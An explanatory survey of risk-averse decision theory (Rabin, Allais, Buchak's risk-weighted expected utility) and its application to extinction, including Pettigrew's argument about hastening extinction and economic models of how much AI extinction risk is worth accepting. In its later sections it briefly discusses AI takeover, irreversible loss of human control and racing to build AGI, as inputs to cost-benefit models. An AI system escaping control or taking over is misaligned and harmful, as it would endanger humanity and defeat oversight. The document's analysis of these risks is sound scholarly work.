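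Safra and Segal (2008) showed in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* that similar arguments apply to a broad range of other theories, so giving up expected utility would not be enough to avoid the problem.

The theorem is a stronger objection to expected utility as a description of how people choose than as advice on how to choose. A person with a moderate γ who wanted to choose consistently could accept small favourable bets. Rabin thinks diminishing returns probably explain much of people's caution about large risks, and he finds expected utility useful for understanding why people insure against them. An estimate of γ for large risks should therefore come from choices with similarly large stakes, not from a refusal to risk $100.

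## Giving extra weight to bad outcomes

Diminishing returns explain caution about money, but not about every good. If saving each additional life matters as much as saving the first, utility rises in proportion to the number of lives saved. Expected utility theory then requires risk neutrality about lives, so an even chance of saving 201 people or nobody is better than saving 100 for certain. Some philosophers think a reasonable person could still choose to save the 100, because people may be averse to risk in goodness itself.

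In Cardiff University's *Choosing a future for humanity* (2021), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew describes a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species, however many she has already seen. She can visit a reserve where she is sure to see 10 new species, or one where she has a 60% chance of seeing 20 and a 40% chance of seeing none. She would see 12 on average at the second reserve, so expected utility theory favours it. Many people would take the sure 10, and Pettigrew does not find that unreasonable.

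A defender of expected utility could reply that someone who takes the sure 10 doesn't value 20 species twice as much as 10. Utility is usually measured from choices among gambles, which supports this reply, so one such example can't settle the matter. A better test would be a set of reasonable choices that no utility function could fit.

### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais proposed such a set in 1953. In *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, Ahmed presents it as a draw of one whole number from 1 to 100. The prizes below are the usual ones.

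| Lottery | Number 1 | Numbers 2–11 | Numbers 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Second | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Third | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Fourth | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Most people prefer the first lottery to the second, because the first guarantees a million dollars. Most also prefer the fourth to the third. They will probably win nothing either way, so they accept a slightly lower chance of winning (10% instead of 11%) for a much larger prize.

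These preferences violate independence. The first two lotteries pay the same as each other on numbers 12 to 100, and so do the last two. On numbers 1 to 11, the first lottery is identical to the third, and the second is identical to the fourth. Independence requires people to ignore the numbers on which two options pay the same, so anyone who prefers the first lottery to the second must also prefer the third to the fourth to satisfy it.

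No utility function fits both preferences. If winning nothing has utility 0, preferring the first lottery to the second requires

0.11 × u($1 million) > 0.10 × u($5 million),

and preferring the fourth to the third requires the opposite. A review of the philosopher Lara Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality* lists three possible responses. One can reject expected utility theory, call the preferences irrational, or describe the outcomes differently so that the theory fits. Buchak rejects the theory.

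### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak's alternative keeps utilities and probabilities but adds a function r, which represents the chooser's attitude to risk. To score a gamble, the chooser puts its outcomes in order from worst to best and starts with the utility of the worst, since they are certain to get at least that much. They then add each improvement over the previous outcome, multiplied by r of the chance of doing at least that well. With utilities u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ u₃ and so on, the score is

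u₁ + r(chance of at least u₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(chance of at least u₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

The function r rises continuously from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the score is ordinary expected utility. *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) points out that the theory therefore permits every preference that expected utility theory permits, and many more. A chooser with r(p) = p² is cautious, because possible improvements are weighted by less than their probabilities, while one with r(p) = √p seeks risk.

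Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, gives an example with utilities of 3, 5 and 6 and probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%. With r(p) = p², the score is

3 + 0.7² × 2 + 0.4² × 1 = 4.14,

compared with an expected utility of 4.8.

For the birdwatcher, the gamble scores 0 + 0.6² × 20 = 7.2, so she takes the sure 10. Under this r, a gamble's value is what the worse of two independent attempts would yield on average. Two attempts at the second reserve would both succeed 36% of the time.

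The same r fits the Allais choices. If $5 million has twice the utility of $1 million, the first lottery scores 1 and the second 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901. The third scores 0.11² = 0.0121 and the fourth 0.1² × 2 = 0.02.

The most cautious version of r stays at zero until the probability reaches one. Only the worst outcome then counts, a rule called maximin. A birdwatcher who followed it would prefer seeing one species for certain to a 99.99% chance of seeing 20. Buchak's theory excludes maximin because r must rise continuously, though p^k comes close when k is very large. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran, 2026) extends the theory to include maximin. If r instead jumps from 0 to 1 at a probability between 0 and 1, the result is a quantile rule. Because Buchak's r always rises with the probability, her rule never favours a stochastically dominated gamble.

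Weighting probabilities can make a person cautious even when the stakes are small, whereas caution that comes from a curved utility function almost disappears. Gamble B has a 10% chance of gaining 200 and a 90% chance of losing 10. For someone with linear utility and r(p) = p², its value is −10 + 0.1² × 210 = −7.9. This person would need a 21.8% chance of gaining 200 to break even, compared with 4.8% for a risk-neutral person. The 21.8% figure would be the same if both amounts were a thousand times smaller.

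Giving extra weight to bad outcomes helps with Rabin's problem. The same chooser would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth, but would accept an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining more than $3,000.

### When caution favours extinction

If people may be cautious about goodness itself, they may be cautious about the future of humanity. One might expect such caution to favour preventing extinction. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, argues that it can do the opposite. His target is longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are ensuring that humanity has a long future and making that future better. Longtermists usually argue that this does the most good on average. Pettigrew's argument has four premises:

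1. The morally correct choice is the one that the correct decision theory recommends, when some of the attitudes it uses are the chooser's own and morality sets the others.
2. The correct decision theory is risk-weighted expected utility.
3. The chooser should use their own probabilities and attitude to risk, if these are reasonable, but a utility function that measures moral goodness.
4. In our present situation, a moderately risk-averse person who does this gets the highest score by making extinction more likely.

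For the fourth premise, Pettigrew adopts a total view, on which the goodness of a future is all the happiness in it minus all the suffering. His unit is one year of human life lived with extraordinary pleasure. He assumes that the long futures last a billion years with about 10 billion people alive at a time, and that the worst suffering is as bad as the greatest pleasure is good. The last column of the table below gives the weight of each future for someone with r(p) = p^1.5.

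| Future | Utility | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Middling (long but mediocre, or happy but shorter) | 10^11 | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | about 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

A donor can give to a charity that lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, or to one that raises the chance of a painless extinction by the same amount. The probabilities of the other futures change in proportion. Lowering the chance of extinction therefore makes both the long happy future and the long miserable one more likely.

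The happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, and the donation to prevent extinction raises expected utility by about a billion units. But the function r gives less weight to a small chance of the best outcome and more to a small chance of the worst, so the happy future has only about a fifth of the weight of the miserable one. The donation to prevent extinction therefore lowers the score by about 9 million units, and the donation to hasten it raises the score by the same amount.

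A person with this r would value an even chance of seeing 100 new species the same as seeing about 35 for certain, so they are not extremely risk-averse. The ranking of the two charities changes when the exponent is about 1.4, and Pettigrew finds that with an exponent of 1.5 or more, the new ranking holds for any prior probability of extinction. He also argues that the conclusion applies to donors who are not risk-averse themselves, because they should take account of the risk attitudes of the people affected.

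The argument is much more sensitive to the chance of misery. If the long miserable future had a probability of one in a billion instead of one in 10 million, even a donor with r(p) = p² would prefer to prevent extinction. It is hard to see what evidence could distinguish these two probabilities. The argument also depends on the assumption that misery can be as bad as happiness is good. Pettigrew considers the possibility that art, science and other achievements add value that suffering can't match. With an exponent of 1.5, the ranking reverses if these achievements make the happy future about three times as good as he assumed.

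If the miserable future were impossible, extinction would be the worst outcome in the table. Shifting probability from extinction to the other futures would then be an improvement under every version of r, by stochastic dominance. A risk-averse person therefore favours whatever makes the worst outcomes less likely or less bad, which is not always survival or delay. They must decide which outcomes are worst before they can know which policy is cautious.

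### Replies to the extinction argument

In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) accept for the sake of argument that a donor should be very risk-averse, but deny that the donor should therefore hasten extinction. A donor who fears a long miserable future can work directly on what might cause it, such as permanent totalitarianism, war or factory farming. Whatever the donor's attitude to risk, a given reduction in the chance of misery is better if it makes a middling or happy future more likely than if it makes extinction more likely. Direct work would also help people alive now.

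Someone might answer that these threats are hard to eliminate and could return at any time over a billion years, while extinction removes them for good. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also argue that nobody can offer the painless extinction in Pettigrew's example. A voluntary end to humanity would require everyone to stop having children, with no accidents. The realistic routes include war with nuclear or biological weapons, runaway climate change and advanced AI. Each could leave survivors in a worse world, and AI might disempower people without killing them all. Trying to hasten extinction in these ways could therefore make the long miserable future more likely.

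This is a strong reply to the practical conclusion, but it does not deny the theoretical one, that a painless end would be the right choice if it were available and direct work were less effective. Pettigrew's calculations also suggest that direct work does not always make it better to prevent extinction. He supposes that both charities spend some of their money on improving any future that occurs. With an exponent of 1.5, a modest improvement is enough to favour preventing extinction. But with an exponent of 2, the charity that promotes extinction is still the better choice even when the money makes middling futures nine times as likely relative to miserable ones, and happy futures eighteen times as likely.

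Others might reject the total view and adopt a common alternative, on which adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse. Steele (2022), in *Neutrality about creating good lives*, was not responding to Pettigrew, but her argument shows that this alternative has an unwelcome consequence, because extra lives can cancel a benefit to people who already exist. Suppose two people each have a welfare of 3. Raising one of them to 4 is an improvement. But if a third person with a welfare of 1 is also added, the new world is no longer better than the original. Three people at 3 would be better than the new world, yet by neutrality they would be no better than the original two. Steele applies this to a future of world peace followed by many excellent lives, which would plausibly be neither better nor worse than extinction.

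Neutrality also does little to weaken Pettigrew's argument. If adding good lives doesn't make the world better but adding miserable lives still makes it worse, the long happy future loses most of its advantage while the long miserable one is still as bad.

One could also treat the conclusion as evidence against the second premise. Risk-weighted expected utility appeals partly because it fits ordinary caution, but few people would think it cautious to end humanity to avoid a one-in-10-million chance of a terrible future. Pettigrew expects many readers to reject the total view or consequentialism (the view that the goodness of outcomes determines what is right) instead, and he takes no position on which conclusion to draw. Risk-neutral longtermism also has consequences that few people accept, such as letting many people die now for a tiny increase in the chance of a long happy future. The extinction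 example therefore counts against Buchak's theory but does not support simple averaging.

### Sure things and sequences

The traditional defence of independence is that a choice between two options should depend only on the cases in which they differ. Suppose a person who prefers the first Allais lottery to the second will learn, before choosing, whether the number is above 11. If it is, the two lotteries pay the same. If it isn't, the choice is between a sure million and a 10 in 11 chance of 5 million. With r(p) = p² and the utilities used earlier, the gamble scores (10/11)² × 2 = 1.65, and the sure million scores 1. So the person prefers the first lottery before learning whether the number is above 11, but afterwards will be indifferent if it is and prefer the second lottery if it isn't.

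Buchak's *Risk and Tradeoffs* (2012) argues that expected utility theory is too narrow because it doesn't let people care about "global" properties of a gamble, such as its worst outcome. Numbers 12 to 100 pay the same in the first two lotteries, but what they pay affects how number 1 compares with the rest of the gamble. When they pay a million, the second lottery introduces the only possibility of getting nothing, but when they pay nothing, both lotteries already include that possibility.

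A defender of expected utility can try to account for the extra weight on bad outcomes by describing the outcomes more fully. Getting nothing after turning down a certain million may be worse than just getting nothing, because of the regret. If the two results have different utilities, the Allais choices no longer conflict with expected utility theory. Buchak objects that if people may describe outcomes however they like, the theory fits any set of choices. With firm limits on the descriptions, some reasonable choices will not fit.

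Pettigrew found a consistent method that divides each outcome's contribution to the risk-weighted score by that outcome's probability. Buchak accepts that the method fits the choices but doubts that the resulting numbers mean anything. In her example, utilities of 3, 5 and 6 become 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4, so the best outcome has the lowest value. Subtracting 3 from all the original utilities should make no difference, but it changes the order of the new values.

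Pettigrew has also argued that expected utilities are more accurate estimates of how well an option will turn out. If one bet pays 100 on heads and another pays 100 on tails, each is worth 50 by expected utility and 25 by r(p) = p². However the coin lands, one bet pays 100 and the other pays nothing, so the squared errors add up to 5,000 for the estimates of 50 and 6,250 for the estimates of 25. Buchak replies that less accurate estimates do not lead anyone to choose an option that is sure to turn out worse. Her reply is convincing if the numbers are meant to guide choices and not to predict results.

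Sequences of choices cause more difficulty. Suppose Samuelson's colleague has straight-line utility and r(p) = p². One toss that wins $200 or loses $100 is worth −100 + 0.5² × 300 = −$25 to him. Two tosses are worth −$12.50, three are worth about +$9, and a hundred are worth about +$4,150. So whatever his wealth, he would refuse one or two tosses and accept a hundred, as the real colleague did.

But the colleague's preferences change as he plays. Before the first toss, the last two of the hundred tosses add about $91 to the value of the series. After 98 tosses, he would pay up to $12.50 to avoid them. If he does not look ahead, he will set out to play a hundred times and stop after 98. If he is a "sophisticated" chooser, who predicts his own later choices and plans around them, and he is free to stop at any time, Samuelson's backward reasoning applies and he never starts. A "resolute" chooser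 makes the best plan at the beginning and sticks to it.

Buchak has argued that both sophisticated and resolute choosers can follow her rule rationally, but the philosopher Rachael Briggs disagrees about sophisticated choosers. In this example, the colleague gives up a series that he values at more than $4,000 if he is sophisticated, and has to play two final bets that he would rather refuse if he is resolute. Someone who maximizes expected utility with a fixed utility function has neither problem, because the plan that looks best at the start still looks best later.

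Briggs also makes the practical objection that, under Buchak's rule, the value of one part of a plan depends on the rest of the plan, which makes it harder to break a large decision into smaller ones. Buchak thinks that people who use her rule can still simplify their decisions in natural ways, but she accepts that the theory has drawbacks.

### Refusing free information

An expected utility maximizer never has reason to refuse free information that won't affect anything else, since they can always ignore it. But a person who gives extra weight to bad outcomes may refuse it.

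Suppose a patient's present condition has utility 6. An operation has an 80% chance of raising it to 10 and a 20% chance of lowering it to 0. With r(p) = p², the operation scores 0.8² × 10 = 6.4, so she would choose it. Her doctor offers a free test that gives an unfavourable result 40% of the time. After an unfavourable result, the operation would have a 75% chance of success and score 5.6, so she would decline it. After a favourable result, the chance of success would be 83% and she would go ahead.

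If she takes the test, she therefore has a 50% chance of ending with 10, a 40% chance of keeping 6 and a 10% chance of 0. This scores

0.9² × 6 + 0.5² × 4 = 5.86,

which is less than 6.4, so she would rather not take the test.

Buchak defends such refusals by arguing that free information may be misleading. The test has a 30% chance of putting this patient off an operation that would have worked, which makes her reluctance easier to understand. But she also knows that if the result were unfavourable, she would think it right to act on it. The defence therefore requires her to distrust in advance a judgment that she would later consider correct.

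Kowalczyk and Venkatesh give an example where nothing can mislead anyone. There is a 30% chance that two planets both become dystopias (utility −100 each) and a 70% chance that both become utopias (+100 each). With r(p) = p², the gamble on one planet scores −2, so extinction, at 0, is slightly better. People on one planet can end their own civilization now and leave the other planet alone, which scores −2. Or they can wait for a technology that has an even chance of letting them prevent civilization on the other planet too. If it works, they will end both civilizations, and if it fails, they will end only their own.

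Waiting scores −15.5, which is worse than both the original gamble (−2) and the sure 0, even though it only adds an even chance of replacing the first with the second. The new middle outcome reduces the utopia's weight more than the dystopia's. Because the function r assigns weights according to an outcome's place in the whole gamble, an even mixture of two prospects can be worse than either one. Buchak's defence does not cover this case, because the people who wait gain an ability and learn nothing that could mislead them.

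### Many risks at once

Extra weight on bad outcomes matters less when a person considers many independent risks together. The birdwatcher with r(p) = p² chooses the safe reserve for a single trip. If she plans eight trips as a package, and the migration is independent each time, she prefers the riskier reserve for all of them. Over a hundred trips, the riskier reserve is worth about 11.4 species per trip to her, close to its average of 12.

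Uncertainty about the rest of life has a similar effect, even on one trip. Suppose the birdwatcher's future pleasure from other sources follows a bell curve with a standard deviation equal to the pleasure of seeing 100 species. If she scores her whole life, the riskier reserve scores about 1.7 species higher, close to its average lead of 2. The Allais preferences can disappear in the same way. With r(p) = p² and the earlier utilities, the second lottery scores higher than the first if the utility of the rest of life has a standard deviation as large as the difference in utility between a million dollars and nothing.

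Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, raise a related objection. In the Allais choices, a prize counts as a final outcome, although winning a million dollars can lead to many different lives. They argue that Buchak's theory is meant to apply to complete descriptions of how things might turn out. Her model becomes risk-seeking under one natural way of describing the Allais gambles completely. Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, defends her treatment of the Allais choices. The objection still matters to anyone who uses her rule for everyday decisions, because the rule's advice may depend on how much of life they include in the calculation.

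Everybody shares the risk of extinction, so good and bad results cannot average out as they could across many independent risks. Pettigrew's table already includes the whole value of humanity's future.

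## How much extinction risk would faster growth from AI justify?

Pettigrew's donors could only slightly raise or lower the chance of extinction. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones studies a bigger choice, in which a society decides how long to use an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill them all. He asks how much extinction risk would be worth accepting, but does not try to estimate the actual risk. His answers depend heavily on how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable as people get richer.

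### When to stop

In Jones's simplest model, the society chooses how many years, T, to use the AI. Each year of use raises consumption per person by a rate g, which he sets at 10%, compared with the United States average of about 2% over the past 150 years. Each year also brings a probability δ of human extinction, for which he tries 1% and 2%, values he calls "completely made up".

To keep the problem simple, the society gets all the growth and faces all the risk at the moment it decides. It survives with probability e^(−δT), and the survivors then consume e^(gT) times as much as today, forever. Death has a utility of zero. If u(c) is the utility of a year of life at consumption c, the best T is the one that maximizes

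e^(−δT) × u(e^(gT)).

The size of the population and the discount rate drop out, because they scale the gains and the losses equally.

Another year of use puts a fraction δ of all future utility at risk, which costs δ × u(c) for each year of life to come. It also raises consumption by g × c, and each extra unit is worth u′(c), the slope of the utility curve. The society should therefore continue until δ × u(c) = g × c × u′(c), or

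u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, the society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times what a person consumes in a year.

Jones estimates the current value of life relative to consumption from the $10 million or so that American policymakers assign to a life. Spread over the 40 years that a 40-year-old might have left, this is $250,000 a year, or about six times average consumption of $40,000. A 1% risk of extinction in the first year of AI is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so that year is worth having. But life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer, so each further year of AI is less worthwhile than the last.

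How soon the risk stops being worth taking depends on γ. Jones uses the utility functions from the first section and adds a constant to each so that a year of life today is worth six times a year's consumption. With present consumption set to 1, logarithmic utility becomes 6 + ln c, and utility at γ = 2 becomes 7 − 1/c. The risk stops being worth taking when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. With logarithmic utility, the value of a year of life is also 6 + ln c, which reaches ten when consumption is 55 times its present level, after 40 years. At γ = 2, the value is 7c − 1, which reaches ten when consumption is only 57% higher than today.

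| γ | Years of use | Consumption afterwards | Risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so none of the three societies should use the AI. Under this calibration, using it for even one year is worthwhile only if the growth rate is more than six times the yearly risk.

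That makes the assumption of 10% growth important. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that "weak links", the tasks that still need people, will probably delay the large gains. Weak links elsewhere may bring the dangers sooner, since an attacker may need to break only one. An AI that brought 5% growth at a 1% yearly risk would fail the test, as would one that brought 10% growth at a 2% yearly risk.

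The 40-year answer is also less firm than it looks, because the second 20 years add little expected utility. For the logarithmic society, expected utility is 6 without AI, 6.55 with 20 years of use and 6.70 with 40. The risk of extinction rises from 18% with 20 years of use to 33% with 40.

Maximizing the chance of benefit would not give a sensible time to stop using the AI. Any use of the AI makes the survivors richer, so the chance of benefit equals the chance of survival, which falls the longer the AI is used. A society that followed this rule would prefer one day of AI to one year, however much growth the year would bring.

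### The same gamble, accepted and refused

The societies in the table face different gambles because each chooses its own stopping time. To isolate the effect of risk aversion, suppose every society is offered only the gamble that the logarithmic society would choose, which has a 67% chance of raising consumption to 55 times its present level and a 33% chance of extinction. A society that declines keeps its present consumption and takes on no added risk of extinction.

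| | Logarithmic utility | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 0 |
| Life now | 6 | 6 |
| Life at 55 times present consumption | 10 | 6.98 |
| Expected utility of the gamble | 0.67 × 10 = 6.7 | 0.67 × 6.98 = 4.7 |
| Break-even chance of survival | 60% | 86% |
| Choice | accept | refuse |

In both columns, the chance of benefit is 67% and average consumption, counting extinction as zero, is about 37 times today's level. The two choosers agree on all the facts and disagree only about how good it would be to be 55 times richer. For the logarithmic chooser, success would add four units to a life now worth six. For the other chooser, life is also worth six now but can't be worth more than seven, so success would add less than one unit.

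The gamble's certainty equivalent is a doubling of consumption for the logarithmic chooser and a permanent 57% cut for the chooser with γ = 2. A bigger prize would not make the gamble much more attractive to the second chooser, because their utility is bounded. Even infinite consumption would lower their break-even chance only from 85.9% to 85.7%.

### A risk taken once

Jones also has a model in which the society either adopts AI permanently or never does. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. Adopting AI carries a one-time, immediate risk that everyone dies. If people survive, consumption grows by 10% a year.

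If W₀ is the value of the future without AI and W₁ is its value with an AI that does no harm, adopting is worthwhile when (1 − δ) × W₁ is greater than W₀. The risk cutoff, the highest probability of catastrophe at which the model still favours going ahead, is therefore

1 − W₀/W₁.

The sums are short for γ = 2. Jones discounts future years at a combined rate of 2%, of which half is impatience (after allowing for births) and half is mortality. Utility t years from now is 7 − e^(−gt), so

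W₀ = 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 350 − 25 = 325,

W₁ = 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 350 − 8.3 = 341.7,

and the cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. The same method gives the other figures below.

| If AI causes no catastrophe, it brings | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the mortality | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
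| Infinite consumption and half the mortality | 95% | 30% | 27% |

At γ = 2, infinite consumption raises W₁ only to 350, because a year can be worth at most 7. Ordinary growth of 2% would deliver 325 of those 350 units. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), which has no ceiling, the cutoff for infinite consumption is 100%. Jones finds this result unappealing and notes that economists mostly work with γ above 1.

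Lower mortality does much more for the cautious societies. Halving it cuts the combined discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, so a constant yearly utility adds up to a third more over the whole future. A 75% chance of a future worth a third more has the same expected value as the original future for certain, so longer lives alone would justify a risk of about 25%. Faster growth accounts for the rest. According to Jones, extinction and ordinary mortality are measured in the same units, years of life, so gains in lifespan don't run into the ceiling on the value of consumption. The next section describes a model that the philosopher Nick Bostrom built around this kind of gain.

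### How bad is extinction?

Giving death a utility of zero doesn't affect the result, because the zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary. The result depends on the difference in utility between death and present life. Jones estimates that difference from what people will pay to avoid small risks to their own lives, and he treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people think the risk of extinction is worse, a question for the section on shared risks.

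The logarithmic chooser accepts the 67% gamble when extinction is a loss of 6 units, but would refuse as well if the loss were more than about 8.1 units. The cutoffs for the one-time risk also depend on the value of life. If a year of life were worth twelve times consumption instead of six, the cutoff for infinite consumption at γ = 2 would drop from 7.1% to 3.8%.

The same assumption explains much of the gap between Jones's results and those of a more pessimistic study. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) calculate what risk a benevolent planner would accept from an AI that takes over the main decisions in the economy. ("p(doom)" is a common nickname for the probability that AI causes human extinction or something comparable.) In their baseline, where γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3% and AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30%, the planner would accept an immediate extinction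 risk of at most 0.28%. The cutoff is 45% with logarithmic utility and about one in 87,000 with γ = 2.

The 0.28% figure is so low mostly because of the utility scale. Growiec and Prettner give zero utility to the minimum consumption that keeps a person alive, and their logarithmic results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum. At γ = 1.5, present life then already has 99.5% of the highest possible utility, so even the best imaginable AI could add almost nothing. Risk aversion can't explain the low figure, because Jones found cutoffs of 35% and 4.9% for values of γ on either side of 1.5, with growth only a third as fast.

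This scale also implies that a year of life is worth about 430 times yearly consumption. With Jones's value of six times and the same growth rates, discount rate and γ, the cutoff would be about 16%. Giving humanity's survival more weight than people's spending on their own safety suggests would be a judgment about how bad extinction is, and a moderately cautious planner need not share it.

Growiec and Prettner also consider later extinction, for instance if an AI's goals start out good but go wrong and can't be corrected. If extinction were certain but delayed, their baseline planner would accept AI only if extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover, while a planner with logarithmic utility would accept a delay of 42 years. If the yearly risk kept rising with the logarithm of consumption, the baseline planner would never accept AI. The baseline planner's results use the same scale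 as the 0.28%, so they are probably too strict for anyone who accepts the usual value of life.

The estimate of what a planner would pay for safety is more robust, because it uses logarithmic utility. To remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year forever. The planner values the future at an average of 20.8 units of utility a year, so a 10% chance of losing it lowers expected utility by 2.08 units a year. Cutting consumption to one-eighth lowers logarithmic utility by the same amount. With Jones's value of life, the planner would still give up about 80%. Even a planner who would accept a 45% risk to get the AI would therefore pay a great deal for a safe one.

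### One γ for everybody

In these models, the same γ describes how people spread consumption over time, how they feel about gambles with money, and how much risk of extinction humanity should bear. Growiec and Prettner admit that these attitudes may not match, and that it is unclear how to combine the attitudes of different people. There is also no record of past choices about extinction from which to estimate γ.

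Even people with the same γ would disagree if they had different incomes. At γ = 2 and a yearly risk of 2%, the average American should refuse the AI. Someone who consumes half as much values a year of life at only 2.5 times their consumption, so they should want to use the AI for more than five years. Someone who consumes twice the average should refuse even at a yearly risk of 1%. Jones draws the same conclusion about poor countries, where higher consumption is worth more relative to life.

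The models also assume that one planner decides for everyone. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) replaces the planner with competing firms. In its model, once the market is large enough, the firms race to build human-level AI even though achieving it has a negative expected value. A regulator can then use a cutoff as a target, but not as a prediction of what will happen.

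### People who do not exist yet

In the one-time model, if AI brings only consumption, a planner who cares more about the distant future accepts less extinction risk. When Jones lowers the combined discount rate from 2% to 0.55%, the cutoff for infinite consumption at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, and it would reach zero if the planner did not discount at all. This is because ordinary growth would make later generations rich anyway, so AI only makes people rich sooner, while extinction would prevent those generations from existing.

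If AI also halves mortality, the cutoff rises to 91%. The model keeps the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality means a population that grows faster forever. The combined discount rate falls from 0.55% to 0.05%, which makes the future worth about eleven times as much. In another of Jones's examples, without permanent population growth, doubling the length of life still justifies a 50% risk.

These very high cutoffs come from adding up the welfare of everyone who will ever live. The blogger harsimony (2024) points out in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* that the acceptable risk then rises linearly with population growth, so fast enough growth would justify almost certain extinction. In harsimony's variants of the model, the cutoff ranged from 8% to 52% and was lowest when extra people added value at a sharply diminishing rate. A planner who is very cautious about consumption can therefore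 still accept a high risk of extinction to create a larger population.

### What happens without AI

In Jones's first model, consumption grows only while the society uses AI. A forum post, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, adds growth of 2% a year when the society isn't using AI. This shortens the best period of use from 37 years to 15 when utility is nearly logarithmic. At γ = 2, with 10% growth from AI and a 1% yearly extinction risk, the society should use AI only if it discounts the future by more than about 7% a year.

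Going without AI may also be riskier than these models assume. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) objects that much of the literature treats stagnation as perfectly safe. If dangerous technologies already exist, further development can lower the total risk, either by providing solutions sooner or by making society rich enough to want to pay for them. The paper finds that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may be high.

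Their objection could change the cutoffs a lot. If a future without AI carried a 5% risk of extinction from other causes, and a harmless AI would remove that risk, the cutoff for 10% growth at γ = 2 would rise from 4.9% to 9.6%. But AI might not remove the other risks, and Growiec and Prettner mention that it could add to them, for example by designing deadly pathogens.

### When society can lower the risk

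All the cutoffs so far are calculated as if the danger were fixed and the only choice were whether to accept it. Jones acknowledges that it might be best to delay AI while safety research makes it less dangerous.

The forum post tests a six-month pause before using an AI that brings 30% growth at a 1% yearly risk of extinction. If the pause lowers the yearly risk to 0.95% or 0.9%, it is worthwhile only when utility is not very curved and either the discount rate is low or the reduction in risk is the larger one. More risk-averse societies gain less from the pause because they would use the AI for less time. At γ = 2, a society would use it for only about five years, so cutting the yearly risk to 0.9% lowers the total extinction risk by only half a percentage point.

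A longer effort could achieve much more if safety research is productive. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) models a laboratory that first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows the development path it would otherwise have taken. Because its computing power keeps growing during the initial safety work, the laboratory later needs a smaller share for development and can use the rest for safety.

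In the main scenario, based on the judgments of a research group, the AI Futures Project, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% risk that humans irreversibly lose control. Gan's policy lowers this to 8%, even when safety research is only just productive enough for the policy to meet its guarantees on both risk and delay. Under the policy, customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. An 8% risk would still be above Jones's cutoff for growth alone at γ = 2, but well below the cutoff for growth with half the mortality. The comparison is rough because losing control need not mean extinction, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

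Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that someone will develop AI and asks how much to spend on safety. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. In his baseline, he assumes a 1% extinction risk that arrives after ten years, sets γ = 2 and places no value on future generations. He also assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of the total risk.

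The best plan in this baseline is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. The chance that this spending prevents extinction is only about one in 300. In the other 299 cases, people give up nearly a sixth of their income for a decade and get nothing for it. A risk-averse maximizer of expected utility would still choose to pay, but someone who went by the chance of benefit would not.

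The best amount to spend on safety depends heavily on how effective the spending is and how large the original risk is. If the spending were only a fifth as effective, or the original risk were 0.1%, the best amount would be zero. Jones therefore ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. If the planner also counts one future generation as large as the present one, the baseline figure rises from 15.8% to 29.5%. In a talk in August 2025, Jones said a much smaller sum, $100 billion a year or about a third of 1% of American GDP, would be straightforward to justify.

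## Longer lives, and the choice between releasing AI now and waiting

In Jones's models, an AI that halved mortality justified much more risk than one that only made people richer. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when it would be best to launch superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) if only the length and quality of life of people now alive mattered. He leaves future generations to later work, along with more exotic questions such as the moral status of digital minds. He simplifies the launch to a single event that either succeeds or kills everyone.

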